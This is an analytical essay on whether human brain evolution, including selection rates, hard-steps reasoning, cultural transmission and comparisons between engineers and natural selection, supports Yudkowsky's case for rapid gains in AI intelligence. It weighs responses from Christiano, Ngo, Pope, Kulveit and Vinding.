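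The pace of brain growth is also weak evidence of how hard larger brains were to evolve. Gingerich estimates that brain size typically changed by 0.15 of a standard deviation from one generation to the next, mostly in steps that cancelled out. If every step had been towards larger brains, the whole increase of 13 standard deviations would have taken about 90 generations instead of 127,600. The pace probably depended much more on how often a larger brain was worth having than on how many ways there were to grow one.

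### Why brains grew instead of shrinking

The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Yudkowsky imagines a mutation that lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, selection should favour a smaller brain, leaving the saved energy for other organs. Human brains instead became about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concludes that better mental algorithms raised the value of additional neurons. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more in total.

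That is a reasonable explanation, but brains would also have grown if the energy to run them had become easier to get. Hubbe and Harvati suggest that meat and cooking may have loosened the limits on brain size by giving people more energy. With more food available, a larger brain can be worth the energy it uses even if its algorithms haven't improved.

Brains might even grow as a by-product of selection on another trait. In the model in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, selection acts directly only on the number of ovarian follicles, which determines fertility. Brains expand because the mutations that change follicle number also change brain size. A later test, *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, found that the model's predictions match the fossils fairly well. Brain growth alone therefore can't prove that selection favored better thinking, though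 these results don't show that human brains grew as a by-product.

Yudkowsky accepts that his argument gives no figure for the returns. It does rule out that extra thinking had become nearly worthless while brains were growing. By the same reasoning, the end of that growth is evidence that returns later fell. He notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, so difficult births probably don't fully explain why human heads stopped growing. In a footnote, he grants that if recent gains in efficiency have made brains smaller, either the value of thinking or the benefit of extra brain tissue must have "leveled off significantly".

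### One species far ahead

Millions of species are poisonous, but none has poisons good enough to dominate the rest. Yudkowsky expects intelligence to follow the same pattern if each improvement is harder to evolve than the last. In that case, chimpanzees should have had time to develop simple strings of words while our ancestors were slowly turning such strings into full grammar.

This assumes that chimpanzees were under similar selection for language and reasoning, but we have no reason to think they were. An elephant's trunk is far longer than any other living animal's nose, but that doesn't show that trunks became easier to improve as they grew. Yudkowsky's own 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* suggests that in our ancestors one mental improvement led to another, in a cascade that never started in chimpanzees. If so, chimpanzees' failure to catch up is no evidence about how hard the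 later improvements were to evolve.

The gap was also much smaller until recently. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, and Püschel and colleagues found that brain size rose faster in Neanderthals than in any other species they studied. For most of the past two million years, brains grew in several species in our part of the family tree. Humans are now alone partly because those relatives died out, possibly because of competition with us. A small advantage can be enough to eliminate a rival that needs the same food and territory.

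### A small mental advantage can pay well

Yudkowsky argues that the benefit per mutation can't have fallen far as brains improved. A mutation with half the advantage has half the chance of spreading. If evolution has to wait for new mutations, half as many succeed and each is worth half as much, so progress falls to a quarter of its earlier rate. A tenfold drop in advantage would slow progress a hundredfold, and brain growth shows no lasting slowdown on that scale.

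But selection depends on the number of surviving offspring. A mutation's selection coefficient, *s*, is the mental improvement it brings multiplied by the proportional increase in offspring per unit of improvement. Suppose an early mutation improves problem-solving by 1%, and each 1% improvement brings 1% more offspring. A later mutation improves problem-solving by only 0.1%, but by then each 1% improvement brings 10% more offspring. Both mutations have a 1% advantage and spread equally fast, although the later one's mental gain is a tenth as large.

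Competition could raise the value of intelligence in this way. When people compete for mates or allies, someone only slightly cleverer than the others may win most contests. Yudkowsky concedes that this can happen when everyone prefers the cleverest available mate. In that case, he says, we should expect less from a similar improvement in an AI, because being slightly better than a rival brings no extra reward on a problem such as protein folding. He still considers this explanation a "baroque" way to fit falling returns to the evidence.

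It is less baroque than he suggests, because he also thinks selection on human brains almost certainly intensified. He argues that the more our ancestors did with their brains, the more their competition depended on who had the better one. But stronger selection on intelligence means that a given mental advantage brings more offspring, and his argument about mutations holds only if that did not happen. If brains improved twice as fast while selection on them became ten times as strong, the improvement per unit of selection fell to a fifth.

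Yudkowsky had earlier written in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that natural selection did not speed up in the human line, and that steady selection had found one easy improvement after another. Under steady selection, faster progress would mean rising returns. By 2013 he accepted that stronger selection could explain the acceleration, so the acceleration was no longer evidence of rising returns. But he argued that a great deal of selection should have produced a very large mental gap between humans and chimpanzees. This argument depends on how much of the gap lies in individual brains and how much in culture.

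Direct estimates of selection for larger brains are low. Roseman and Auerbach calculate that over long periods a brain 10% larger than average brought about 0.1% more offspring, after accounting for its disadvantages. Combining their figure for heritable variation with Gingerich's average rate of increase in brain size gives about 0.01%, so even 0.1% may be too high. These are averages over long periods in which selection often reversed, and they describe selection on brain size rather than on thinking. But they show that brains could grow through variants with advantages far below the 3% in Yudkowsky's example, since drift outweighs selection only when the advantage is much smaller still.

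### Running out of useful mutations

Returns can also fall because fewer useful mutations are left to find, even if each one is as useful as before. Suppose that a copying error at any of 1,000 places in the genome would improve the brain and give a 1% advantage. In an effective population of 10,000, with one error per hundred million bases, such a mutation arises about once in five generations and has a 2% chance of spreading, so one succeeds about every 250 generations. If only 100 such places remain, one succeeds about every 2,500 generations, and progress is ten times slower even though each successful mutation spreads as fast as before.

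The formula for the spread of a single mutation does not rule out that intelligence became harder to evolve as brains improved. Yudkowsky's 2008 post illustrates how improvements can run out with a parable about creatures that evolve arithmetic. They first evolve the ability to add five to a number, which solves some of their problems, and then the ability to add six to odd numbers. Eventually these special cases cover nearly every problem they meet, so a general ability to add would no longer help them reproduce, even though it would be a large mental improvement.

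If helpful mutations became scarcer, the growth of ability should eventually have slowed. Fossils show no lasting slowdown in brain growth until very late, but brain size is the trait least likely to reveal a shortage because so many genes affect it. Mutations that improved reasoning or language could have become scarcer while brains kept growing, and geneticists have no estimate of how many were available at any date.

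### A scaled-up primate brain

Cell counts support Yudkowsky's description of the human brain as a scaled-up chimpanzee brain, with a larger prefrontal cortex but no new organs. In 2009 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to the number expected in a primate brain of its size.

*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* found that the human brain is 238% larger than expected for a primate of our body mass, or about 3.4 times the expected size. Its parts did not all grow in proportion. The medulla, which connects the rest of the brain to the spinal cord, is large for a primate of our body mass but small for one with our brain size.

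The human brain's wiring differs too. Preuss (2013), in *Human Brain Evolution*, explains that from the 1970s many neuroscientists believed the cortex had much the same organisation in all mammals, apart from its size. They had little chance to test this in humans and apes, because tracing connections between brain regions required killing the animal. Brain scans can now follow the larger bundles of fibres in living subjects. Comparisons of humans, chimpanzees and macaques have found human-specific connections between regions involved in complex thought, and studies of post-mortem brain tissue have found differences in how cells are arranged.

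So "scaled-up" describes the number of neurons and the overall anatomy better than it describes the connections. Yudkowsky doesn't think size was the main improvement either. He argues that if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, evolution would have done it much sooner, since selection can change the size of an organ quickly. Gingerich's figures support the point about speed. But the disadvantages of a large brain might also have caused the delay, so the delay is only weak evidence that better algorithms account for most of the improvement.

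### Improvements that have to wait for one another

Yudkowsky attributes the absence of new organs to serial dependence, meaning that a mutation useful only alongside another cannot spread by selection until the other is common. A series of such mutations can produce parts that all need one another. Suppose B is useful only with A, and C only with both. If a new version of A that works only with B and C later replaces the original, removing any one of the three breaks the mechanism, even though selection built it one useful step at a time.

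When each improvement depends on the one before it, the waiting times add up. With a 1% advantage and an effective population of 10,000, a new mutation takes about 900 generations to reach half the population. If mutations at any of 100 places in the genome could supply the next part, a successful one takes another 2,500 generations to appear. Each step in the chain therefore takes about 3,400 generations, and the human line has had time for about 70 steps since it split from the chimpanzee line. Improvements that don't depend on each other can spread in the meantime, so there was time for 1,600 changes in total. But few of them can have formed long chains, which a complicated new organ probably needs.

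The real limit could be looser, because the next part may already exist in the population as a harmless variant. It could also be tighter if only one particular mutation works, because a specific base would then take about 250,000 generations to change, or roughly the whole period since the split.

Serial dependence also makes returns harder to measure. A population under intense selection may quickly use up its independent improvements and then have to wait for parts that must evolve in order. Further selection would achieve little during the wait, even if the next improvement to the mind was large. The low returns would result from how selection searches, so we could infer little from them about how hard the improvement is to design.

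### A model in which intelligence rises and levels off

*The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) simulates populations in which social competition drives brain evolution. Males invent strategies for winning contests over mates and can learn strategies from one another. One set of genes controls how easily a male learns, and another controls how many strategies his brain can hold. Both abilities reduce his chance of survival. Each simulated population had 50 to 150 individuals, about the size of an early human social group.

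For thousands of generations, almost nothing happens. A male who learns easily but can't store what he learns is worse off for it, and so is one with plenty of storage who can't learn. Intelligence begins to rise only when both abilities appear together and last long enough for their owners to learn something useful. With realistic settings, this takes between 5,000 and 25,000 generations, limited mainly by the supply of new mutations. It happens sooner in larger populations and when more genes affect each ability.

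Once intelligence starts to rise, it rises quickly. Each improvement lets males learn more strategies and win more mates, and both abilities reach high levels within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations. Gavrilets and Vose estimate that the whole process takes 10,000 to 20,000 generations, or 250,000 to 500,000 years at 25 years per generation. The rise then stops, and learning ability settles at a middling level, where the disadvantages of a better brain cancel its advantage in winning mates.

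Gavrilets and Vose gave every gene for a given ability the same effect, so the last mutation adds as much ability as the first. In that sense returns never fall, although the plateau makes it look as if they do. Learning ability stops growing because its drawbacks catch up with its benefits, and storage stops growing because it reaches the maximum the model allowed. Mutations that add equal amounts of ability can therefore produce a long delay, a rapid rise and a plateau, so we can't tell how hard a brain was to improve from the shape of the curve alone.

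The plateau also depends on the rewards for winning. In one set of simulations, Gavrilets and Vose reduced the number of mates available to the most successful male from 20 to 5. Average learning ability fell from 0.36 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average number of strategies stored fell from 57 to 47.5, out of a possible 64. They warn against applying the model directly to human history, and it doesn't explain why only one lineage became so intelligent. But it does show that a large change could take only a few hundred thousand years once the right conditions exist.

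### Hard steps and lucky planets

Our own history is also less reliable as evidence for a more general reason. Only planets where intelligence evolved have inhabitants who can study how hard it was to evolve. Even if intelligence appeared on just one planet in a trillion, its inhabitants would look back on an unbroken series of successes.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this problem in 2012. The answer depends partly on a dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Some rules favour theories on which there are many observers, and therefore theories on which intelligence evolves easily, while others do not. According to Yudkowsky's summary of their analysis, any correction needed resembles a result that the economist Robin Hanson reached in 1998. Hanson found that if intelligence required several very unlikely steps, then on planets where all of them occurred, the steps should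 be spaced roughly evenly through the planet's history, however difficult each one was.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks in a row. Some of the locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred, so nearly everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, the hundred-hour locks take no longer than the ten-hour ones, because anyone who spent long on either kind ran out of time. On average, the successful lockpickers spend about 50 minutes on each lock and finish with about 50 minutes left.

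To see why, suppose that lock A takes anywhere from 0 to 200 hours to open and lock B anywhere from 0 to 20, with all times in each range equally likely. People who open both in a total of two hours are as likely to have spent an hour and a half on A and half an hour on B as the reverse. Lock A's greater difficulty makes these people rarer, but it doesn't change how they divided their time.

A hard step, in this sense, is one that would usually take longer than a planet remains habitable. The origin of life and the first complex cells are plausible candidates. A hard step in the last few million years is implausible, because a hard step should typically take up a large share of the planet's history. If five hard steps filled the four billion years between the first life and us, any given one would have only about a 0.6% chance of taking six million years or less, and about a 5% chance of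 taking 50 million years or less. Yudkowsky therefore also thinks a hard step between a mouse-like ancestor and humans is unlikely, though possible.

This rules out only extreme difficulty. A change that takes a typical lineage 100 million years is not a hard step on a planet that stays habitable for billions. But if 20 lineages of intelligent animals are evolving separately, the first to make the change will take about five million years on average. Those who later study the fossils will be descended from that lineage, so the change will look 20 times easier to them than it was for a typical lineage. Our view of the human line could be biased in this way even if no step was hard in Hanson's sense.

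In 2025 Daniel Mills and colleagues challenged the hard-steps model. They argued that the major steps may have been likely once the Earth's environment allowed them, for example once the air had enough oxygen, and that intelligence appeared late because the right conditions did. The even spacing of the lockpickers' times would then be a poor guide, since changes in the planet would have determined when the steps happened. They also argued that a step may look unique because other lineages that took it have since died out, or because the first lineage to take it prevented others from doing so. If human-level intelligence is unique for either reason, its uniqueness isn't evidence that it was hard to evolve, or that it became easier to improve as brains got better.

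## How much of the human advantage comes from brains, and how much from culture?

Much of what people can do depends on knowledge that earlier generations gathered, so changes to the brain may explain only part of the gap between chimpanzees and humans. If about 1,600 genetic changes to the brain produced the whole gap, small changes to a mind can have enormous effects. But if most of the gap comes from accumulated knowledge, the genetic changes improved each brain less, and a similar improvement to an AI might achieve less.

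Nobody can simply divide the human advantage into a share from brains and a share from culture. A chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't learn physics, and neither would a child raised outside any human culture. It is easier to ask how far a human brain surpasses an ape's before culture has had much time to shape it, and whether a jump like the human one could happen again.

### The cultural intelligence hypothesis

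*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared two explanations of human ability. The general intelligence hypothesis is that larger brains make humans better at every kind of thinking, from memory to long-range planning. The cultural intelligence hypothesis is that humans evolved special skills for learning from other people, communicating with them and working out what they intend. On this view, children use these skills to absorb what their group knows, which leads to most of the other differences between adult humans and apes.

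If the cultural hypothesis is right, there should be an age before schooling when children do about as well as apes on physical tasks but are already far better at social ones. If the general hypothesis is right, children should be ahead by about the same amount on both.

Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. In the physical tasks, the participants had to track a reward as cups were moved, choose the larger of two quantities, or tell from a rattle which cup held the reward. In the social tasks, they had to copy a demonstrated solution, use an experimenter's pointing or gaze, or infer what she was trying and failing to do. The table gives the share of correct responses.

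| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The totals fit the cultural hypothesis well, but they depend heavily on a few trials. The causality score includes one trial in which the subject had to use a stick to reach a reward. Chimpanzees succeeded 74% of the time and children only 23%. On the other three causality tasks, children averaged 80% and chimpanzees 63%. Social learning was tested in only three trials, but without them the children's lead over chimpanzees on the social tasks falls from 38 percentage points to 20.

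Guessing also makes some of the differences on the physical tasks look smaller than they are. The rattle task had two cups, so a subject who understood nothing would still be right half the time. The children scored 85% and the chimpanzees 61%. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, the children knew it on 70% of trials and the chimpanzees on 22%. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's intentions as one example.

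### Is the comparison fair?

In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) argue that this experiment and others like it fail to separate species differences from differences in upbringing and testing. The children had spent their whole lives among people who point at things and hand them over, while most of the apes had much less of this experience. In an earlier study of pointing, children did better than apes on average, but the only two apes raised in a human cultural environment did about as well as the children. Two apes is a very small sample, but the result suggests that upbringing matters.

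Their objection that apes sit behind bars while children don't is weaker here, because the children in the 2007 experiment also faced the experimenter through a plastic window. *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions* describes a later test in which children aged 18 months and three years chose correctly with or without a barrier. But nearly all the children got the top score, so the test could not have detected a small effect of the barrier. Some dogs also did worse behind a barrier.

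Tomasello and Call (2008) answered similar criticisms from the primatologist Christophe Boesch. They pointed out that nobody had shown captive apes to have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and that apes raised by humans seem to have more. The second point partly supports the critics, though, because if living with people improves an ape's scores, it probably explains some of the children's lead as well. Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, add that many captive apes lost their mothers when young, which may affect how they learn from others.

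The children's age makes the physical result hard to interpret too. They were two and a half, while the chimpanzees were ten on average. Human brains mature slowly, so toddlers could tie with much older chimpanzees even if adult human brains have a general advantage. Testing older people wouldn't settle the matter, because they have absorbed more culture.

The tests may also be too crude to measure general ability. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 13 macaques and 5 baboons, which scored about as well as the apes. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only in spatial tasks and tool use, despite having much larger brains. Ravens also did about as well as apes, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. If these tests barely separate a chimpanzee from a macaque,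 a tie between a chimpanzee and a child is weak evidence that their general abilities are equal. The large difference in social learning, 86% against 10%, is harder to dismiss.

Even if selection mainly favoured learning from others, it may also have improved individual reasoning. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. Under similar zoo conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. That result would be expected if the same mental abilities help with both learning from others and learning alone, although two species can differ for many other reasons. So culture could have driven the evolution of human intelligence and still left people with much better brains.

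### Did selection start to favour something new?

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, offers another reason not to expect AI to repeat the human jump. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which is about the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, he argues that natural selection did not optimize chimpanzees for technology, science or accumulating culture, because their success depends mostly on other skills. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at culture but failed to spread because they brought little immediate benefit.

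Natural selection doesn't favour a trait because it will help an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of shared knowledge goes to the group. When circumstances changed and cultural skills became advantageous, selection could improve them quickly. On this account, the human jump came from a change in what selection favoured. AI developers want useful systems at every stage, so they should make such improvements as they become available, and progress should be more gradual than it was in human evolution.

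This is a good reason not to infer from the human jump that intelligence always improves in jumps. But the jump still shows that a design can work far outside the tasks it was selected for. Selection for making stone tools and dealing with rivals produced brains that could later do nuclear physics, which no ancestor had needed. AI developers might also come across a design that works far beyond its training tasks.

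Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, tests Christiano's argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue all the simple, powerful improvements to AI. He also considers three reasons why other animals lack advanced cultural skills, with rough probabilities that each is the most important:

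- The skills are not very useful without human-level general and social abilities (40%).
- They would be useful, but selection does not directly favour them (45%).
- They are too complex to evolve without those other abilities (15%).

Only the second fits Christiano's argument well. The other two suggest that progress in one ability can suddenly make another valuable or possible, which could happen in AI even if developers aim at usefulness throughout.

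A group could know much more without anyone becoming more inventive if its members copied skills more accurately. Suppose each learner has a probability *p* of copying a skill correctly, and passes it to one other person. The skill then lasts for 1/(1 − *p*) learners on average, which is 10 learners at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. If the group invents one skill per generation, it will eventually hold about 10, 20 or 100 skills at a time. Reducing copying errors from one in ten to one in a hundred could therefore give the group ten times as many skills. This means we can't work out how much brains improved from the size of the cultural gain alone.

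The second reason has its own difficulties. Language needs a speaker and a listener who trusts the speaker, so it may bring little benefit to the first animal that has it. But Ngo points out that many kinds of helpful behaviour have overcome similar problems, for example by starting among relatives. If a simple form of culture would have been even more useful to chimpanzees, it is puzzling that it didn't start the same way.

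Ngo finds it plausible that chimpanzees could acquire useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong artificial selection. Three thousand years is only about 120 chimpanzee generations. Dogs provide some support, since people have in effect selected them for living in human society, and Herrmann and colleagues report that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. Kalan and Tennie describe captive apes that learned to imitate on command through training alone, without any selection, and whose brain scans changed as they improved. But neither dogs nor trained apes build on one another's inventions over generations, so it is unclear whether more selection of this kind would ever lead to human-like culture.

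A reader on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, replied that simple changes must have existed, since humans evolved, and that what matters is whether AI developers would miss them. The first claim is too strong, because human evolution shows only that some series of changes worked, and 1,600 changes over 240,000 generations may not be simple.

Developers can miss things. Ngo's example is the neglect of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could help chimpanzees. Developers may train AI on whatever they can easily measure and hope that other abilities follow. An important ability could then go undeveloped for the same reason that culture did in apes.

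### Passing on what one generation learns

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains the human jump more specifically. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, broad rise in an AI's abilities.) Nearly everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Its genes pass on, but selection changes them far more slowly than a brain learns. Humans got around this loss by teaching their children, so progress could accelerate enormously even if brains were improving only gradually.

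Pope argues that AI has no comparable loss to eliminate. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model on data that people have already collected, rather than training millions of small learners for a lifetime each and then deleting them all to make a slight change to the design. Each new model usually starts from scratch, but it uses much more computing power than the last. If each uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest, so reusing their training would save little.

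He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, because AI systems could speed up AI research or gather new training data themselves, for example by running biology experiments. But he expects a smaller jump than the human one, because neither route would put as much previously wasted learning to use.

In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit disputes Pope's history. Animals already passed on a good deal without genes. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers affect their offspring through hormones, and beavers inherit dams. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Kulveit takes these "mirror neurons" as a sign that monkeys had plenty of capacity for learning by imitation. If so, a lack of that capacity can't have held their ancestors back.

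The 2007 experiment seems to count against this, because chimpanzees copied the demonstrated solution only 10% of the time. Kulveit's reply to this kind of evidence is that humans have evolved for perhaps ten thousand generations in a world shaped by culture, and children may have become good at copying because there was already so much worth copying. Similarly, he argues, chihuahuas are much tamer than wolves, but domestication need not have started because their wild ancestors were unusually tame.

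He suggests instead that culture may have taken off like an epidemic. If each person who knows a practice passes it to 0.9 others on average, the practice reaches about ten people and dies out. At 0.99 it reaches about 100. Above 1, it can keep spreading while people change and improve it. A tiny difference near this threshold would have had huge consequences, and culture could then have led to the use of fire, symbolic language and the division of labour.

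People might also have found the first successful practice by luck. Kulveit imagines a world in which repeating one particular 128-bit message, about 16 characters of text, gives a person a 50% advantage. People there could be well able to pass on messages but not have found the right one. If human culture began with a discovery like that, AI might make a similar one, and Pope's explanation wouldn't rule that out.

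Kulveit doesn't claim to know which account is right, and he is sceptical of strong conclusions from human evolution in either direction. His objection therefore weakens Pope's case against a sudden jump without giving much reason to expect one. He also doubts that AI already passes on its learning efficiently. In 2023, a user could teach OpenAI's GPT-4 something new, but the model retained none of it in the next conversation.

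### Can the jump happen only once?

Yudkowsky considered a related objection in his 2013 report. People have reached the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, but there are far more people, and they can share what they know. The discussion of Kulveit's post gives a chimpanzee population of 100,000 to 300,000, so humans outnumber them by at least 27,000 to one. The more of the human achievement that numbers and communication explain, the less is due to better brains. If the main gain came from starting to accumulate knowledge, further improvement in brains might never bring another gain as large.

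In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding argues that humans went from having neither symbolic language nor cumulative technology, which improves over generations, to having both. AI can extend both, but it can't repeat the step of first acquiring them. He also argues that most of the human advantage developed between early humans and people today. Early humans could probably have learned modern science, but nobody was there to teach them. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and farming began only about 12,000 years ago, so most of our technical progress came very late and probably needed little change to the brain.

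Yudkowsky replies that every advance happens only once, as the invention of the steam engine did, but new advances keep coming. Humans may also have barely begun to share knowledge. Printing came after speech and writing, and it seems to have led to larger gains than either. Humans still can't copy a complete skill from one brain to another or make a thousand duplicates of Einstein, but AI systems might do both.

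The first step could still have been the most valuable. Yudkowsky grants that going from no sharing to 1% might multiply a society's achievements more than going from 1% to 99%. In the copying example above, however, improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes a skill last ten times as long, just as improving it from 90% to 99% did. This benefit must have a limit in practice, since old skills become obsolete, but nobody knows how close human culture is to it.

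A second possible threshold is the ability to reason abstractly. It lets people grasp ideas that chimpanzees can't, such as the number thirty-seven, and perhaps a mind that has it can eventually understand anything. Yudkowsky thinks this is the weaker argument. Someone who can't understand linear algebra could, with unlimited time and paper, follow written rules for simulating the mathematician John von Neumann, and would still not understand linear algebra. Yudkowsky is willing to believe that humans have crossed important thresholds, but doubts that such a young species is already 99% past them "rather than 10% or 0.03%". Humans still can't add hardware to their brains, rewrite their own code or carry out very long chains of reasoning without error.

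Vinding uses chess ratings to suggest that there is less room above human ability than people suppose. A beginner starts at around 300, the highest human rating is 2,882, and perfect play might rate about 3,600. But chess is a small, closed game with a best possible move in every position, so it is a poor guide to how much better a mind could be at science. Yudkowsky bases his case for further jumps partly on evolution, but mainly on what computers can do that brains can't. He admits that historical growth records can hardly confirm or refute claims about thresholds.

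### What evidence would separate these views?

Researchers could raise apes and children in more similar surroundings and test them the same way. If the gap in social learning nearly disappeared, Leavens and colleagues would be right that upbringing explains much of it. If the gap remained, inherited differences would be the more likely cause.

Researchers could also follow children through later childhood in societies that teach different things. Herrmann and colleagues cite a study in which young children had spatial preferences like those of great apes, while older children had the preferences of their own culture. If most physical skills changed this way, culture would explain much of the adult advantage. If children everywhere began to outperform apes at the same age, even on problems their culture had never taught them, the maturing of the human brain would explain more of it.

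Dating the genetic changes that make children good at copying would help to decide between Pope and Kulveit. If the changes came before tools began to improve steadily, better transmission could have caused the jump. If they came afterwards, they were probably a response to it. Geneticists can't currently identify these changes, let alone date them.

Biologists could test Christiano's argument more directly by breeding a fast-reproducing social animal for copying skill over many generations. If the animals began to build on one another's discoveries, natural selection had probably failed to produce a simple, useful change. If progress stopped until the breeders also selected for memory or reasoning, Ngo's other explanations would be more plausible.

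AI developers could run another test by holding a model's design and computing power fixed and changing only how well its copies share what they learn. If better sharing kept producing large gains, this would support Yudkowsky's view that humans are barely past the communication threshold. If the gains soon faded, most of the benefit would probably have come from the first step, as Vinding supposes.

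## Why might designers improve minds faster than natural selection did?

Designers might improve AI much faster than natural selection improved brains, even if nothing like the human jump can happen again. The middle estimate is one adaptive brain change every 150 generations, or about 3,750 years. A team of programmers who found one comparable improvement a year would be about 3,750 times as fast. But nobody knows how many adaptive mutations equal one engineering improvement, so comparing how the two processes work is more useful.

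### What engineers can do that selection can't

Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine that car engines had improved since the Model T at the pace of natural selection. Each 2% improvement would have taken a thousand generations to spread and would have had only a 4% chance of spreading at all. Engineers can put a better engine in every new car, and programmers can copy a better program in minutes. Natural selection makes up some of the difference by spreading many variants at once.

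Natural selection also tests mutations very noisily. A breeder who tried to detect a mutation's 1% advantage by counting surviving offspring would need about 80,000 carriers and 80,000 non-carriers before the difference reached two standard errors, given ordinary random variation in family size. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, suggests that designers could build artificial environments that test the behaviour they want much more cleanly. (TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) Designers could also use smaller populations. The number of animals in the wild depends on food and space, and is probably far larger than an efficient search for intelligence would need.

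Foresight lets engineers reach designs that selection almost never reaches. Freely rotating wheels are very efficient, yet they have evolved only a handful of times. One such wheel is part of ATP synthase, a molecular machine that helps supply cells with energy. An animal gains nothing from half a wheel, so selection can't build one in stages. An engineer can picture the finished wheel, work backwards from it, and keep developing a design that doesn't work yet.

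AI developers have less foresight than wheelwrights because they choose a neural network's architecture, data and training method rather than designing its skills directly. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the network's parameters in small steps, each meant to reduce its errors. This is much more efficient than waiting for random mutations, since every step uses an estimate of which way to move each parameter. But as in natural selection, each step depends only on what helps immediately. Developers can use foresight when they choose the architecture and method, though they often have to run an experiment to find out whether an idea works.

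Engineers can also combine parts from unrelated designs. Recombination brings useful mutations together only within a species, so improvements to human brains never reached chimpanzees. An AI developer can borrow a method from a rival, from another field or from neuroscience. It is harder to borrow what a network has learned. Developers can copy a whole model, but Yudkowsky describes a possible future in which AI designs differ so much that retraining on the same data is easier than transferring another system's knowledge.

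Engineers may improve a design much faster than selection does and still take a long time to match what selection has already produced. In a brief comparison by Paul Christiano, which Cotra cites, human technologies typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. The AI systems of 2020 also learned far less efficiently than people do. Cotra estimates that the language model GPT-3 trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that engineers had not yet built a machine that could fully replicate itself, as every bacterium can.

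### The Homo erectus example

Yudkowsky compares the two processes using difficulty curves, which show how much effort each further gain in intelligence takes. He expects engineers to need less effort than selection at every level, because foresight and abstract reasoning should keep working where random mutation gets stuck. Selection has a head start of hundreds of millions of years, but he finds this less daunting because a single mutation spreads so slowly.

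Yudkowsky then imagines that engineers take 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*, and that this AI is not clever enough to help much with the work. He would be astonished if human-level AI took another 90 years, because selection took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from there to us. Cotra dates the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, and Yudkowsky puts *Homo erectus* at 1.8 million years ago, so the step from *Homo erectus* to us took 0.3% of the time. If engineering followed the same proportions, the step to human-level AI would take about three months.

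Engineers could be faster than natural selection at every stage of building a mind, but by different amounts. Yudkowsky's claim alone implies only that they should need less than 1.8 million years to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. He admits that engineers might find everything up to *Homo erectus* far easier than selection did, and the rest only slightly easier. They could then take 80 years to reach the *Homo erectus* level and another 90 to reach the human level. He thinks this unlikely because nothing we have observed suggests it. Humans and chimpanzees also share most of their brain architecture, so anyone who could build a *Homo erectus* brain would already have done most of the work of building a human one.

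Yudkowsky also says that if he turned out to be wrong, he would conclude that engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like its brain. AI has developed much like that. Programs beat the best human chess players decades before any could hold a conversation, and language models learned to write proofs without first going through a stage that resembled a mouse or an ape. Since AI never had a *Homo erectus* stage, the short time between *Homo erectus* and us is weak evidence about how long any stage of AI development should take.

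### How many mutations did each success take?

The 1,600 brain changes are only the ones that succeeded. A research programme with 1,600 successes might have been easy or extremely hard, depending on how many attempts failed.

If the human line had between 10,000 and 100,000 births per generation, there were 2.4 to 24 billion births in 240,000 generations. At 60 new mutations per birth, that makes roughly 140 billion to 1.4 trillion mutations, or 90 million to 900 million for every brain change that selection kept. This is a serious objection to the argument that few changes mean an easy problem, because a designer who needed 90 million attempts for each improvement would make no progress.

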